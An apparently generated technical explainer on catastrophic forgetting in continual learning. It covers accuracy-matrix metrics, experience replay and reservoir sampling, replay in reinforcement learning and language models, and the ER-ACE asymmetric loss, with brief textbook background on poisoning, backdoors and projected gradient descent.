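# How experience replay, ER-ACE and iCaRL limit forgetting, and what adversarial data does to them

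## Forgetting, rehearsal and how they are measured

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks without full access to the data from earlier ones. A neural network trained this way tends to forget the earlier tasks abruptly, which is called catastrophic forgetting. One group of methods, known as rehearsal or replay, reduces this by storing a few old examples in a buffer and training on them again alongside the new data. Experience replay is the simplest version. ER-ACE (experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy) changes the loss on the new data, and iCaRL (incremental classifier and representation learning) also changes how the model chooses a class. All three depend on data from outside and store part of it for reuse, so someone who can tamper with that data may be able to damage old knowledge, new learning or both.

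In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen showed that a neural network can forget an earlier task soon after it starts learning a new one. They trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all, then trained it on 17 problems involving the number two. After a single round on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones properly. It got worse even at 1+2 and 2+1, which belonged to both sets. Ratcliff found a similar collapse in models of recognition memory in 1990. These results were a surprise because Hinton and co-workers had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks, as *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts. Lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting, since the same network can learn both tasks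 when the examples are interleaved. Rehearsal tries to approximate that interleaving with very little stored data.

### Why a step on new data raises the old loss

Training changes a network's weights, written θ, in small steps. Each step starts from the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes giving how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The training program then subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is a small number called the learning rate. Let L be the average loss on the old data, g its gradient, and h the gradient of the loss on the new data. A step on the new data alone takes θ to θ − ηh, and for small η the old loss becomes

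L(θ − ηh) ≈ L(θ) − η (g · h).

The dot product g · h multiplies the two slopes for each weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, learning the new data also lowers the old loss, and if it is negative, the old loss rises. Suppose a network has only two weights, with g = (1, 2), h = (3, −2) and η = 0.1. The dot product is 3 − 4 = −1, so the step raises the old loss by about 0.1 and lowers the new loss by about 1.3. Ordinary training on new data does not measure the rise in the old loss.

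Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, based a training rule on the sign of this dot product. Before each step, their method compares the new gradient with the gradient on stored examples from each earlier task. If any of the dot products is negative, it replaces the new gradient with the nearest vector that has no negative dot product with any of the earlier tasks' gradients. The relation is symmetric, because g · h equals h · g, so *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) treats it as a property of pairs of examples, where learning either one helps the other (transfer) or harms it (interference).

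How much a real network forgets depends heavily on the data. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay*, Du (2025) trained a classifier on five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair after another, with all ten digits as possible answers throughout. Accuracy on the first pair fell from 99.4% just after training to 41.3% at the end. With a buffer of roughly a thousand old examples, it ended at 95.2%. On flight-delay records split into five consecutive periods, there was almost no forgetting, and accuracy on early periods rose slightly on average with or without replay. Du attributes the difference to gradients that were opposed for the digits and aligned for the flight records. This explanation is plausible and the results fit the formula, but they don't really test it because the paper reports no measured dot products.

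Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured these dot products in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*. They proved that the rise in an old task's training loss is at most minus the sum of the dot products, each weighted by its learning rate, plus a term that grows with the square of the learning rate. They tracked both sides of this bound on Split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks. The measured forgetting was close to the weighted sum when the learning rate kept shrinking across the whole sequence, but the two differed visibly when the learning rate restarted for each task. At a constant rate the sum was large and positive, especially for the earliest tasks, which by the simple formula would mean that old tasks had improved. The dot product is therefore a good guide to the effect of one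 small step, but a much poorer guide to the total effect of thousands of large steps.

### Stability, plasticity and the kinds of task sequence

Stability is how well a model keeps its accuracy on old tasks through later training. Plasticity is how well it learns a new task, measured just after training on that task. Methods that improve stability often reduce plasticity. Freezing every weight, for example, would prevent forgetting but also prevent learning. In Du's digit experiment, replay raised final accuracy on the third pair from 21.5% to 51.2%, but lowered accuracy just after training on that pair from 89.8% to 83.6%.

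How hard the problem is depends on what the model has to answer at test time. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) set out a division that most later work follows. Take the ten digits again, in five tasks of two:

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the task's identity along with the image, and has only to choose between, say, 4 and 5.
- In domain-incremental learning it does not receive the identity, but the question has the same form throughout, for instance whether the digit is even or odd.
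- In class-incremental learning it must name the digit out of all those seen so far, with no hint about the task.

Forgetting is much easier to avoid when the model is told which task each input belongs to, because it could then use a separate network for each task and forget nothing. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a task contains only one class, naming the task also identifies the class. Class-incremental learning has the added difficulty that the model must distinguish classes that never appear together in the new data. A network trained first on the digits 0 and 1 and later on 8 and 9 never sees a 0 alongside an 8 unless a buffer supplies the 0. ER-ACE and iCaRL both address class-incremental learning.

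Experiments also differ in how often the model sees each example. In multi-epoch training, it makes many full passes (epochs) through a task's data before the next task begins. In single-pass or online training, each example arrives once, in a small batch, and is available later only if the buffer keeps it. Single-pass training can still include several updates on each batch. Soutif-Cormerais, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation on Online Continual Learning*, made three updates on each arriving batch of CIFAR-100 images, pairing it with different buffer examples each time.

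Single-pass training also causes error through underfitting, because the network has not trained long enough to learn the task. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues ran the same procedure on a shuffled stream, which mixes all the classes, so there is no sequence of tasks to forget. The network reached only 35.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 28.2% for experience replay on the sequential stream. By these figures, the order of the data lowers accuracy by about seven points, and most of the error would occur even on shuffled data. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) also criticizes one-epoch experiments for making forgetting hard to separate from underfitting.

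### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed the evaluation method that most of the field still uses. After training on each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task and records the results in a matrix, where R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Three measures summarize this matrix, with T as the total number of tasks.

- Final average accuracy is the mean of the last row, R(T,1) to R(T,T).
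- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T,j) − R(j,j) over all tasks j before the last. A negative value means that later training did harm.
- Forgetting, in the version of Chaudhry and colleagues, is the mean over the same tasks of the best accuracy on task j at any point before the last task, minus R(T,j).

Here is an invented case with three tasks. Model B differs from model A only on task 2, which it learned badly.

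| | A: task 1 | A: task 2 | A: task 3 | B: task 1 | B: task 2 | B: task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.80 | – | – | 0.80 | – | – |
| After task 2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | – | 0.84 | 0.40 | – |
| After task 3 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

For model A, final average accuracy is (0.54 + 0.60 + 0.90)/3 = 0.68. Backward transfer is [(0.54 − 0.80) + (0.60 − 0.90)]/2 = −0.28. Forgetting is [(0.84 − 0.54) + (0.90 − 0.60)]/2 = 0.30. Forgetting is larger in magnitude than backward transfer because accuracy on task 1 rose from 0.80 to 0.84 during task 2 before it fell to 0.54. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting from the peak because comparing only the first and last values misses such a gain and its later loss.

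Small differences in how forgetting is defined can change the result considerably. Du averages forgetting over all five digit pairs, including the last, whose forgetting is zero by construction, and gets 35.2 points for training without replay. Averaging over only the first four pairs, as in the definitions above, gives 44.0.

Model B's final average accuracy is 0.56, well below A's. But its backward transfer is −0.21 and its forgetting is 0.23, which both look better than A's, because B has less accuracy to lose on task 2. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) defines stability as one plus backward transfer, which gives A 0.72 and B 0.79. The paper also computes a plasticity score and combines the two, which helps in a case like this because stability alone would rank the worse model higher.

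The missing piece is the mean of the diagonal, (R(1,1) + … + R(T,T))/T, usually called learning accuracy. It is 0.87 for A and 0.70 for B. A little algebra ties it to the other two:

final average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer.

A low final accuracy can therefore come from poor learning, later loss, or both. Any two of the three quantities determine the third, which lets us reinterpret older results. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one plain network on 20 tasks of rotated digits. With one epoch per task, it had a final average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five epochs, these were 0.43 and −0.40. The extra training made forgetting five times worse, but the identity implies that it also raised learning accuracy from about 0.61 to 0.81. The one-epoch network forgot less partly because it had learned less in the first place, though its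 final accuracy was still higher.

Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Importance of Being Lazy* that this dependence has produced misleading conclusions in the literature. They instead measure the relative drop, which is the share of the initial accuracy that later training removes. On task 2, model A loses a third of its initial accuracy and model B loses 40%, so the relative drop ranks the models in the opposite order from the plain drop. The relative drop is an improvement, but it stops working when an attack on learning is very effective. If a class starts at 2% accuracy, the ratio is mostly noise, and if it starts at zero, the ratio is undefined.

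Chaudhry and colleagues measure failure to learn separately, as intransigence. They train a reference model on the data of all tasks so far and subtract the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's. If the reference reached 0.92 on task 2, intransigence there would be 0.02 for A and 0.52 for B. This takes an extra training run for each task, so many papers report plain learning accuracy instead. *Forget About It* (2025) explains that unless learning accuracy is reported next to forgetting, readers can mistake low initial learning for good retention. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines all of these measures. Reporting both learning and forgetting matters more than usual for poisoned data, since some attacks target plasticity and can leave the forgetting score low.

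In class-incremental learning, accuracy on old classes may also drop just because the model has more classes to choose from. With two classes per task, it chooses between two answers after the first task and among ten after the fifth. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues note that average forgetting mixes this growing difficulty with real loss of knowledge. Their alternative, cumulative forgetting, tests the model on all classes from the first k tasks together and permits only those classes as answers. For a given k, the possible answers stay the same as training continues, so a falling score is better evidence that the model has lost knowledge.

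### Poisoning, evasion, backdoors and projected gradient descent

None of these measures distinguishes accidental damage from deliberate damage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters training examples or labels, or adds new ones, so that the model trained on them performs worse. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a finished model misclassifies it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data to link a hidden pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to a chosen class, then adds the same pattern to inputs at test time. The model behaves normally on clean images but gives the chosen class when the pattern appears.

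Many of these attacks compute their changes by projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the same machinery as training but points it at the input, holding the weights fixed. Let x₀ be the original image, y its correct label, ℓ the loss, and xₖ the image after k steps. One step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, xₖ, y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓ ℓ gives, for each pixel, how the loss would change if that pixel became brighter. The sign function keeps only the sign of each value, so every pixel moves by the small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel more than ε from its value in x₀ back to that limit, and keeps all pixels within the valid brightness range. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in one direction, and the projection undoes a fifth step. To push the image towards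 a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

In an evasion attack, the loss in this formula is the attacker's whole objective. Poisoning is harder to compute because the harm appears only after the victim has trained on the altered example, so the attacker has to estimate the effect of that training. One way to estimate this is with the first-order formula for forgetting. The attacker changes the new examples, within ε, so that their gradient h points as directly as possible against the old gradient g.

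## Experience replay: the buffer and the joint update

Experience replay adds a gradient from stored examples to every step on new data. Lin used it in 1992 to train programs that learn by trial and error, and Robins studied rehearsal as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting in 1995. For classification, the usual algorithm repeats four operations for each batch that arrives:

1. Receive a batch B of new labelled examples.
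2. Draw a batch R at random from the buffer, usually as large as B.
3. Take one gradient step on the summed loss, L(B) + L(R).
4. Apply a storage rule, which decides which examples from B enter the buffer and which stored ones they replace.

The buffer stores examples from B only after the update step, so R cannot contain them, though it may contain earlier examples from the current task. The loop does not use task boundaries.

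The first-order formula shows what the extra batch does. Let r be the gradient on R, with g the gradient on all the old data and h the gradient on the new batch, as before. After the joint step, the old loss is

L(θ − η(h + r)) ≈ L(θ) − η (g · h) − η (g · r).

If the buffer represented the old data perfectly, r would equal g and the last term would always lower the old loss. In the earlier two-weight example, with g = (1, 2), h = (3, −2) and η = 0.1, the old loss now falls by 0.4 instead of rising by 0.1. The new loss falls by 1.2 instead of 1.3. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's projection would leave the old loss unchanged and lower the new one by 1.28. Their method only blocks harmful steps, while replay keeps training on the old task. (Many programs average the loss over both batches instead of adding, which has the same effect as halving the learning rate.)

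How well r protects against forgetting depends on the buffer. Once the network fits every stored example almost perfectly, r is close to zero and gives no protection until the loss on those examples rises again.

### Reservoir sampling

The buffer has room for M examples, but the stream can be any length. Reservoir sampling, which Vitter described in 1985, keeps a uniform random sample of everything seen so far, even when the stream's length is unknown. It stores the first M examples. For each later example, number t in the stream, it draws a random whole number j from 1 to t. If j is M or less, the new example overwrites slot j. Otherwise, the algorithm discards it.

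After n examples, with n at least M, each one is in the buffer with probability M/n. The proof is by induction. When n = M, the buffer holds every example, so the probability is M/M = 1. Now suppose the claim holds for some n, and example n + 1 arrives. It enters if j takes one of M values out of n + 1, which has probability M/(n + 1). Any earlier example is in the buffer with probability M/n, by assumption. It loses its place only if j equals its slot number, so it stays with probability n/(n + 1). The probability that it is in the buffer after this step is therefore

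(M/n) × (n/(n + 1)) = M/(n + 1),

which is the claim for n + 1. With M = 100, for instance, the thousandth example enters with probability 10%, and the very first example has by then the same 10% chance of still being there.

These odds apply to single examples, so each class gets slots roughly in proportion to how often it appears in the stream. A corrupted example also has the same chance as a clean one of entering the buffer and staying there.

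### Ring buffers and very small memories

A ring buffer divides its M slots equally among the C classes, and a new example replaces the oldest one of its own class. This guarantees every class its share, but the designer has to know C in advance, slots for future classes stay empty early in training, and the stored examples of a class never change once the class stops appearing.

The guarantee matters most when M is close to C. If 85 equally common classes share 85 slots, reservoir sampling stores one example per class on average, but each class has about a 37% chance, (1 − 1/85)⁸⁵, of having none. About 31 classes would then have no examples to rehearse. The chance falls to about 5% with three slots per class and is negligible with thirteen.

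Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, compared the two rules at these sizes. They split CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes, used three tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate, and trained on the other 17 in a single pass. Each step combined ten new images with ten from the buffer. The experiment was task-incremental, with a separate output layer for each task. The table gives final average accuracy in percent. A-GEM is a version of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's projection method that needs less computation.

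| Images stored per class | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with reservoir sampling | 53.1 | 59.7 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| Replay with ring buffer | 56.2 | 60.9 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| A-GEM | 54.9 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 63.1 |

Without a buffer, the network ended at 40.6% accuracy. Storing one image per class in a ring buffer raised accuracy by 15.6 points and cut forgetting from 0.27 to 0.13. On the other three benchmarks, the same memory added 16.7 points (digits with shuffled pixels), 14.3 points (miniImageNet, everyday photographs) and 9.3 points (bird species). Reservoir sampling did worse than the ring buffer on all four benchmarks with one image per class, and better on all four with the largest memory. Some of the gaps are no bigger than the variation between runs, but the pattern is consistent and fits the arithmetic above. Chaudhry and colleagues also tried a hybrid that uses reservoir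 sampling until some class is down to its last example, then protects a minimum per class. With 85 slots, it roughly matched or beat both rules throughout the sequence.

Selecting the stored examples more carefully helped little. One rule stored the images closest to the centre of each class, and another stored those closest to the centres of several clusters within the class. Both came within half a point of the ring buffer on CIFAR-100 with one image per class. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that predict the airflow around cars. Compared with adaptation without replay, keeping a random or a deliberately varied tenth of the old designs reduced errors on the old task by 16% to 21%, and the varied selection was only one or two points better. Keeping all the old designs reduced errors by 36% to 42%,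 about twice as much.

Some of the gain in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiments probably came from extra practice as well as better retention. On the bird images, replay with ten images per class reached 76.5%, while a network trained on all the tasks together in one pass reached only 65.6%. The jointly trained network had no sequence of tasks to forget, so replay must have had some other advantage, most likely that it trained on the stored images many times. The CIFAR-100 results also suggest this. If accuracy on each task peaked just after training on it, learning accuracy was about 66% without a buffer and 68% with one stored image per class. Replay did not reduce plasticity here, although it did in Du's class-incremental digit experiment, at least on the third pair. The extra practice increased training time from 87 seconds to 116, while A-GEM took 230.

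### Why repeated training did not ruin generalization

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato rejected training directly on the buffer in 2017 because they expected the network to overfit the stored examples. Their concern was reasonable, since in the last CIFAR-100 task, training draws 2,500 images from a memory of 85 over 250 steps, so each stored image comes up about 29 times while each new image comes up once.

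Chaudhry and colleagues investigated this with two tasks of rotated digits and a memory of ten images, one for each digit in the first task. Accuracy on the first task was 85% just after the network had learned it. When they trained the network further on the ten stored images alone, it overfit, classifying those images perfectly while its accuracy on the first task fell to 40%. When they trained it on the second task and the ten images together, it again memorized the images, but its accuracy on the first task was higher than after training on the second task alone, regardless of the difference in rotation.

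Their explanation is that the new data acts as a regularizer, which restricts how the network can fit the stored images. Many weight settings classify ten images correctly, but most of them are useless for other digits. Far fewer also classify thousands of slightly rotated digits correctly, and those are more likely to rely on features that both tasks share.

This protection depends on the new task being reasonably similar to the old one. When the rotation was so large that an upside-down 2 could look like a 5, training on both the stored images and the new data reduced accuracy on the first task to 30%, ten points lower than training on the stored images alone. The new data had become a harmful regularizer without being designed as one. The experiment also used the same ten classes in both tasks, so it is weaker evidence for class-incremental learning, where the new images belong to different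 classes.

### Buffer size in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and learns from rewards. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018) trained agents on three tasks in simulated 3D environments, repeatedly cycling through them for 900 million frames. Their method, CLEAR, learns from an equal mixture of new and replayed experience. Unlike plain replay, it corrects for the fact that an older version of the agent chose the replayed actions. It also includes behavioural cloning, a penalty that grows as the agent's action probabilities and reward predictions on replayed frames move away from the stored ones.

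They compared a buffer of 450 million frames, half the stream, with buffers of 50 million and 5 million. The smaller buffers used a form of reservoir sampling that gives each stretch of experience a random number on arrival and keeps the stretches with the highest numbers. The table gives the reward on each task, averaged over the whole of training.

| | Explore | Collect objects | Keys and doors |
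|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| CLEAR, 450 million frames | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR, 50 million frames | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| CLEAR, 5 million frames | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |

Shrinking the buffer to one frame in 180 lowered the average reward by about 3% on the first task and hardly at all on the others. But averages over a whole run smooth out short drops, and the curves over time showed some forgetting with the smallest buffer. Rolnick and colleagues suggest overfitting may be the cause. Most of the benefit came from replay itself, since the version without cloning achieved 79% to 93% of the improvement on each task.

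Five million frames is still a very large memory compared with 85 images, and each task soon recurred. Both conditions favour replay. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise finds replay methods strongest when old situations recur, and identifies maintaining a useful buffer over long streams as their main bottleneck.

Rolnick and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from the buffer. These agents forgot very little, but average reward on the third task fell to 13.39. They also learned an additional task less well the later it appeared, because its frames made up a smaller share of the buffer. When agents learned from an equal mixture of new and replayed experience, the timing made no difference. This is a good reason to reserve part of every step for new data.

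### Dark experience replay

Dark experience replay applies an idea similar to behavioural cloning to classification. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* introduced it in 2020. Each slot in the buffer holds an image x, its label y and a vector z, which contains the raw scores that the network gave to every class around the time when the image entered the buffer. In the DER++ version, the loss is

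L(B) + α · mean ‖f(x) − z‖² + β · mean ℓ(f(x), y),

where f(x) is the network's current scores, both means are over stored examples, and α and β set the weight of each term. With α = 0 and β = 1 this is plain experience replay.

The stored scores contain more information than the label, which specifies only the correct class. For a picture of a cat, the scores might be 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −2 for truck. Matching all three preserves what the network had learned about how cats resemble dogs. Matching raw scores also avoids the loss of detail from converting them into probabilities.

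Knowing which task an image came from helps most when the buffer is small. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* found that plain replay with 200 slots was barely better than no replay in class-incremental learning. Chaudhry and colleagues also stored about one image per class and gained around 15 points on CIFAR-100, but their model was told the task. Results from task-incremental experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much a tiny buffer will help when the model doesn't know the task.

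Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) that DER++ can still overfit a small buffer because it matches old scores only on the stored images. Their method also matches the previous network's scores on all the new images. They report that it beats DER++ by 9.2 points on CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks and by more than 17 points on Tiny ImageNet with ten. But it needs more computation, because a frozen copy of the old network has to process the new data too. Such comparisons usually give each method the same buffer size, which is fair when memory is scarce but doesn't show which method performs best with a fixed amount of computation.

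### Imbalance, storage and privacy

The joint update favors new classes even when the buffer is balanced. In the last of Chaudhry and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tasks, each step uses ten new images from five classes, or two per class, and ten replayed images from up to 85 classes, or about 0.12 per class. A new class therefore appears at least 17 times as often as an old one. With a single output layer for all classes, training on a new image raises the score of its own class and lowers all the others, and replayed images rarely raise the score of any given old class again. Chaudhry and colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate output layer for each task. A larger replay batch would reduce the imbalance, but it would require more computation and give the new data less influence. Plain replay also allows the internal features of old classes to shift abruptly when new classes first arrive,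 which is the problem ER-ACE addresses.

The buffer often needs little storage. For example, 85 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images take up about 260 kilobytes. Privacy can restrict replay much more, because an organization may have no right to keep any old data. It could instead train a generator to produce artificial examples for replay, but Zhuo and colleagues point out that this takes a long time and can give poor results on complex data.

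A language model can generate the replay data itself. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes a model with two million parameters that learned addition, digit reversal, digit sorting and addition modulo 1000, one after another. Training the model on examples it had generated of the earlier tasks eliminated forgetting, with no stored data. Three-digit problems are very easy to generate, though, so the result may not carry over to richer data. Generating the data also doesn't solve the privacy problem by itself. The generated examples looked exactly like the original training data, which would be harmful if that data were medical records.

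### Replay in language models

Continued pre-training means further training of a language model on a large body of new text. Disk space is cheap enough to store all the old text, so the main drawback of replay is the extra computation. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether this computation would be better used to train a larger model. The researchers trained Llama-style models on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in each language. Replayed text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch. A 25% share requires a third more computation per new token, and a 50% share doubles it. The table gives the final loss averaged over the three languages, where lower is better.

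| Model size | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million parameters | 3.23 | 2.86 | 2.65 |
| 560 million | 2.90 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| 5.7 billion | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.97 |

A modest amount of replay was clearly worthwhile. The 560-million-parameter model with 25% replay reached 2.40, better than a model nearly twice its size without replay, and used less computation. The paper concludes that beyond 25%, a larger model is a better use of computation than more replay. That conclusion is less certain because it relies on curves fitted to only four model sizes. Among the models actually trained, the 560-million-parameter model with 50% replay matched the 1.1-billion-parameter model with 25%, using roughly three quarters of the computation.

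Much of the benefit also appeared before there was anything to forget. Just after the English stage, the 560-million-parameter model had an English loss of 3.30 without replay and 2.55 with 50% replay. By the end of training, these had risen to 4.20 and 3.12. So 0.75 of the final gap of 1.08 existed before the model saw any French, probably because the buffer also replays English during the English stage, which gives the model extra training steps on the same text. After the English stage, the largest model's English loss rose by only 0.10 without replay and 0.07 with 50% replay. These results are good evidence that replay is a sensible use of computation, but much weaker evidence that it prevents forgetting in large models.

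The same experiments included an improvement on plain replay. After every 500 batches, the program keeps only a tenth of the change in the weights over those batches. In theory, this favours weights for which the gradients of different batches have positive dot products. With this method and 25% replay, the largest model reached a loss of 0.91, compared with 0.97 for plain replay at 50%, which needs 1.5 times as much computation. In 2019, Chaudhry and colleagues found that an earlier form of this combination was less accurate than plain replay on CIFAR-100 with one image per class, and slower, taking 755 seconds instead of 116. The newer version adds almost no computation, so the computational case for plain replay is weaker than it was.

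Other recent work adjusts how much old text to replay or selects which text to replay. *Replay on Demand* (2026) sets the amount by how far the model's loss on old text has risen above the original model's. Models trained this way forgot substantially less than models trained without replay, but the method can only respond to forgetting that shows up in the available old text. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), language models had 50 examples of each new task, and choosing which examples to replay gave higher final accuracy than plain replay. The compared methods used equal amounts of data, but not necessarily equal computation. Replay-based methods remained the strongest group when the experimenters repeated the test on two other model families.

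## ER-ACE: separate losses for new and replayed data

Even with replay, accuracy on old classes can drop suddenly when new classes arrive. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues, 2022) traces much of this drop to the loss on the new images. Experience replay scores each new image against all the old classes from the first step, before the network has learned what the new class looks like. The paper's method, ER-ACE, keeps the buffer and the joint update but scores new images only against the classes in the incoming batch.

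### Representation drift

In an image classifier, the layers before the final one turn an image x into a list of numbers, f(x), called the image's features or representation. The final layer holds one vector w for each class, called the class's prototype, and scores the class by how well w matches f(x), for instance by their dot product. In a well-trained network, images of the same class have similar features, which lie near that class's prototype.

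The network has no suitable features for a class it has never seen, so the first images of that class often land near or between the clusters of old classes. Caccia and colleagues found that experience replay then mainly moved the old classes rather than the new images, and that this took only a few steps.

They measured the movement as representation drift, which is the distance that one training step moves the features of an image:

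drift(x) = ‖f(x) after the step − f(x) before the step‖.

With all features scaled to length 1, the drift is 0 if the features don't change and 2 if they reverse direction. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split into five tasks of two classes each, the drift of stored images and the gradient on the features of old classes both rose sharply when a new task began. ER-ACE kept the drift much lower. Under experience replay, accuracy on the first task also dropped at the switch and recovered only with a large buffer, while ER-ACE showed no drop.

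In plots of the features during the second task, the two old prototypes were far from the images of their own classes after 100 steps of experience replay with 20 stored images per class. By the end of the task, the images formed clear clusters again, but the prototypes still did not line up with them. Under ER-ACE, the old prototypes stayed close to their images.

This evidence links drift to forgetting without showing that one causes the other. Kazanskii (2026) tested the link more directly in *Geometry of Forgetting*, measuring movement between epochs instead of between single steps. On handwritten digits, the movement peaked at each task switch, and the rate at which correct answers turned wrong peaked one epoch later. On three of four benchmarks, the distance an image had moved predicted fairly well whether the network had forgotten it, with scores of 0.70 to 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing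 and 1 is perfect. On the fourth, Tiny ImageNet, the score was only 0.51.

Kazanskii then added a penalty for drift, the movement of stored images' features away from their original positions. With the best of four penalty strengths, forgetting under experience replay fell by 6 to 9 points on every benchmark, which is reasonable evidence that drift causes some of the forgetting. But final accuracy clearly improved only on the two simpler datasets, so reducing drift does not always produce a better classifier.

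### The asymmetric loss

Let z_c be the network's score for class c, and let C be the set of classes that compete for an image. The cross-entropy loss on an image x with label y is

ℓ(x, y; C) = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_c) ),

where the sum runs over the classes in C. Experience replay puts every class seen so far into C, for new and replayed images alike. ER-ACE uses two different sets:

loss = Σ ℓ(x, y; C_curr) over the incoming batch B + Σ ℓ(x, y; C_all) over the replay batch R.

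Here C_curr contains only the classes that appear in B, and C_all contains every class seen so far. One way to implement this is to set the scores of the excluded classes to a huge negative number, which takes almost no computation. Like plain replay, ER-ACE does not use task boundaries.

The gradient of ℓ with respect to the score z_c is p_c − 1 for the correct class and p_c for every other class in C, where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. The gradient is zero for classes outside C. Suppose classes 1 and 2 are old, the incoming batch contains classes 3 and 4, and an image of class 3 has scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for classes 1 to 4.

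| | Class 1 (old) | Class 2 (old) | Class 3 (correct) | Class 4 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability, experience replay | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gradient, experience replay | 0.61 | 0.22 | −0.92 | 0.08 |
| Probability, ER-ACE | – | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient, ER-ACE | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

Training subtracts the gradient, so experience replay lowers the score of class 1 the most. This happens because the new image resembles class 1, and the same resemblance makes the step harmful. If scores are dot products, the step changes the prototype of class 1 from w₁ to w₁ − 0.61η f(x). For an old image x′ of class 1, the score for class 1 then falls by 0.61η f(x) · f(x′), and the score for class 3 rises by 0.92η f(x) · f(x′). The damage is greater when the network computes more similar features for the two images.

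With η = 0.1 and f(x) · f(x′) = 1, the old image's lead for class 1 over class 3 shrinks by about 0.15. Under ER-ACE, the lead shrinks by 0.05, because the prototype of class 3 moves but w₁ does not. These figures include only the change in the prototypes from one new image, and replayed images of class 1 would increase the lead.

Experience replay also moves the new image's features away from w₁ and w₂. All images pass through the same network, so the features of similar old images move with them. ER-ACE removes that push, but it still moves the new image's features towards w₃ and away from w₄. This changes network weights that the old classes also use, so some drift remains. *PCR* (2023), a paper on a rival replay loss, points out that ER-ACE blocks only the gradient from new images to the prototypes of old classes.

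### How replay separates old and new classes

The loss on the incoming batch teaches the network to tell class 3 from class 4, but not to tell either from class 1. The network must learn that from replay. Once a new image has entered the buffer, the program can draw it for a replay batch, where the loss compares its class with all the others.

By the time the image is replayed, the network has usually learned something about the new class, so the gradient is smaller than the one experience replay gave the image when it arrived. The two gradients would be identical if the image's scores had not changed. If the scores have become 2, 1, 3 and 0, the gradient is about (0.24, 0.09, −0.36, 0.03), so the downward push on class 1 is 0.24 instead of 0.61. The replay batch also contains old images, which raise the scores of their own classes. ER-ACE therefore delays and weakens the conflict between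 old and new classes, but the conflict must still occur for the network to tell them apart.

The delay slows learning, so ER-ACE trades some plasticity for stability. If classes are equally common and the buffer is filled by reservoir sampling, images from the fifth of five tasks grow from none of the buffer to a fifth of it during that task. A replay batch of ten therefore contains at most about two of them on average. In Caccia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, experience replay reached high accuracy on the current task very quickly, while ER-ACE learned it more slowly and reached what they describe as reasonable accuracy.

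Old classes also remain under some pressure from replay itself. Dai, Roongjirarat and Ye (2026), in *Beyond Class Marginals*, consider a final layer that adds a constant, the bias, to each class's score. For an old class c that appears in neither batch, the incoming images contribute nothing to the gradient of this bias under ER-ACE, and the replayed images contribute

Σ p_c(x) over the replay batch R,

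which is always positive. Plain gradient descent lowers the bias at every such step, and it cannot rise until class c returns in one of the batches.

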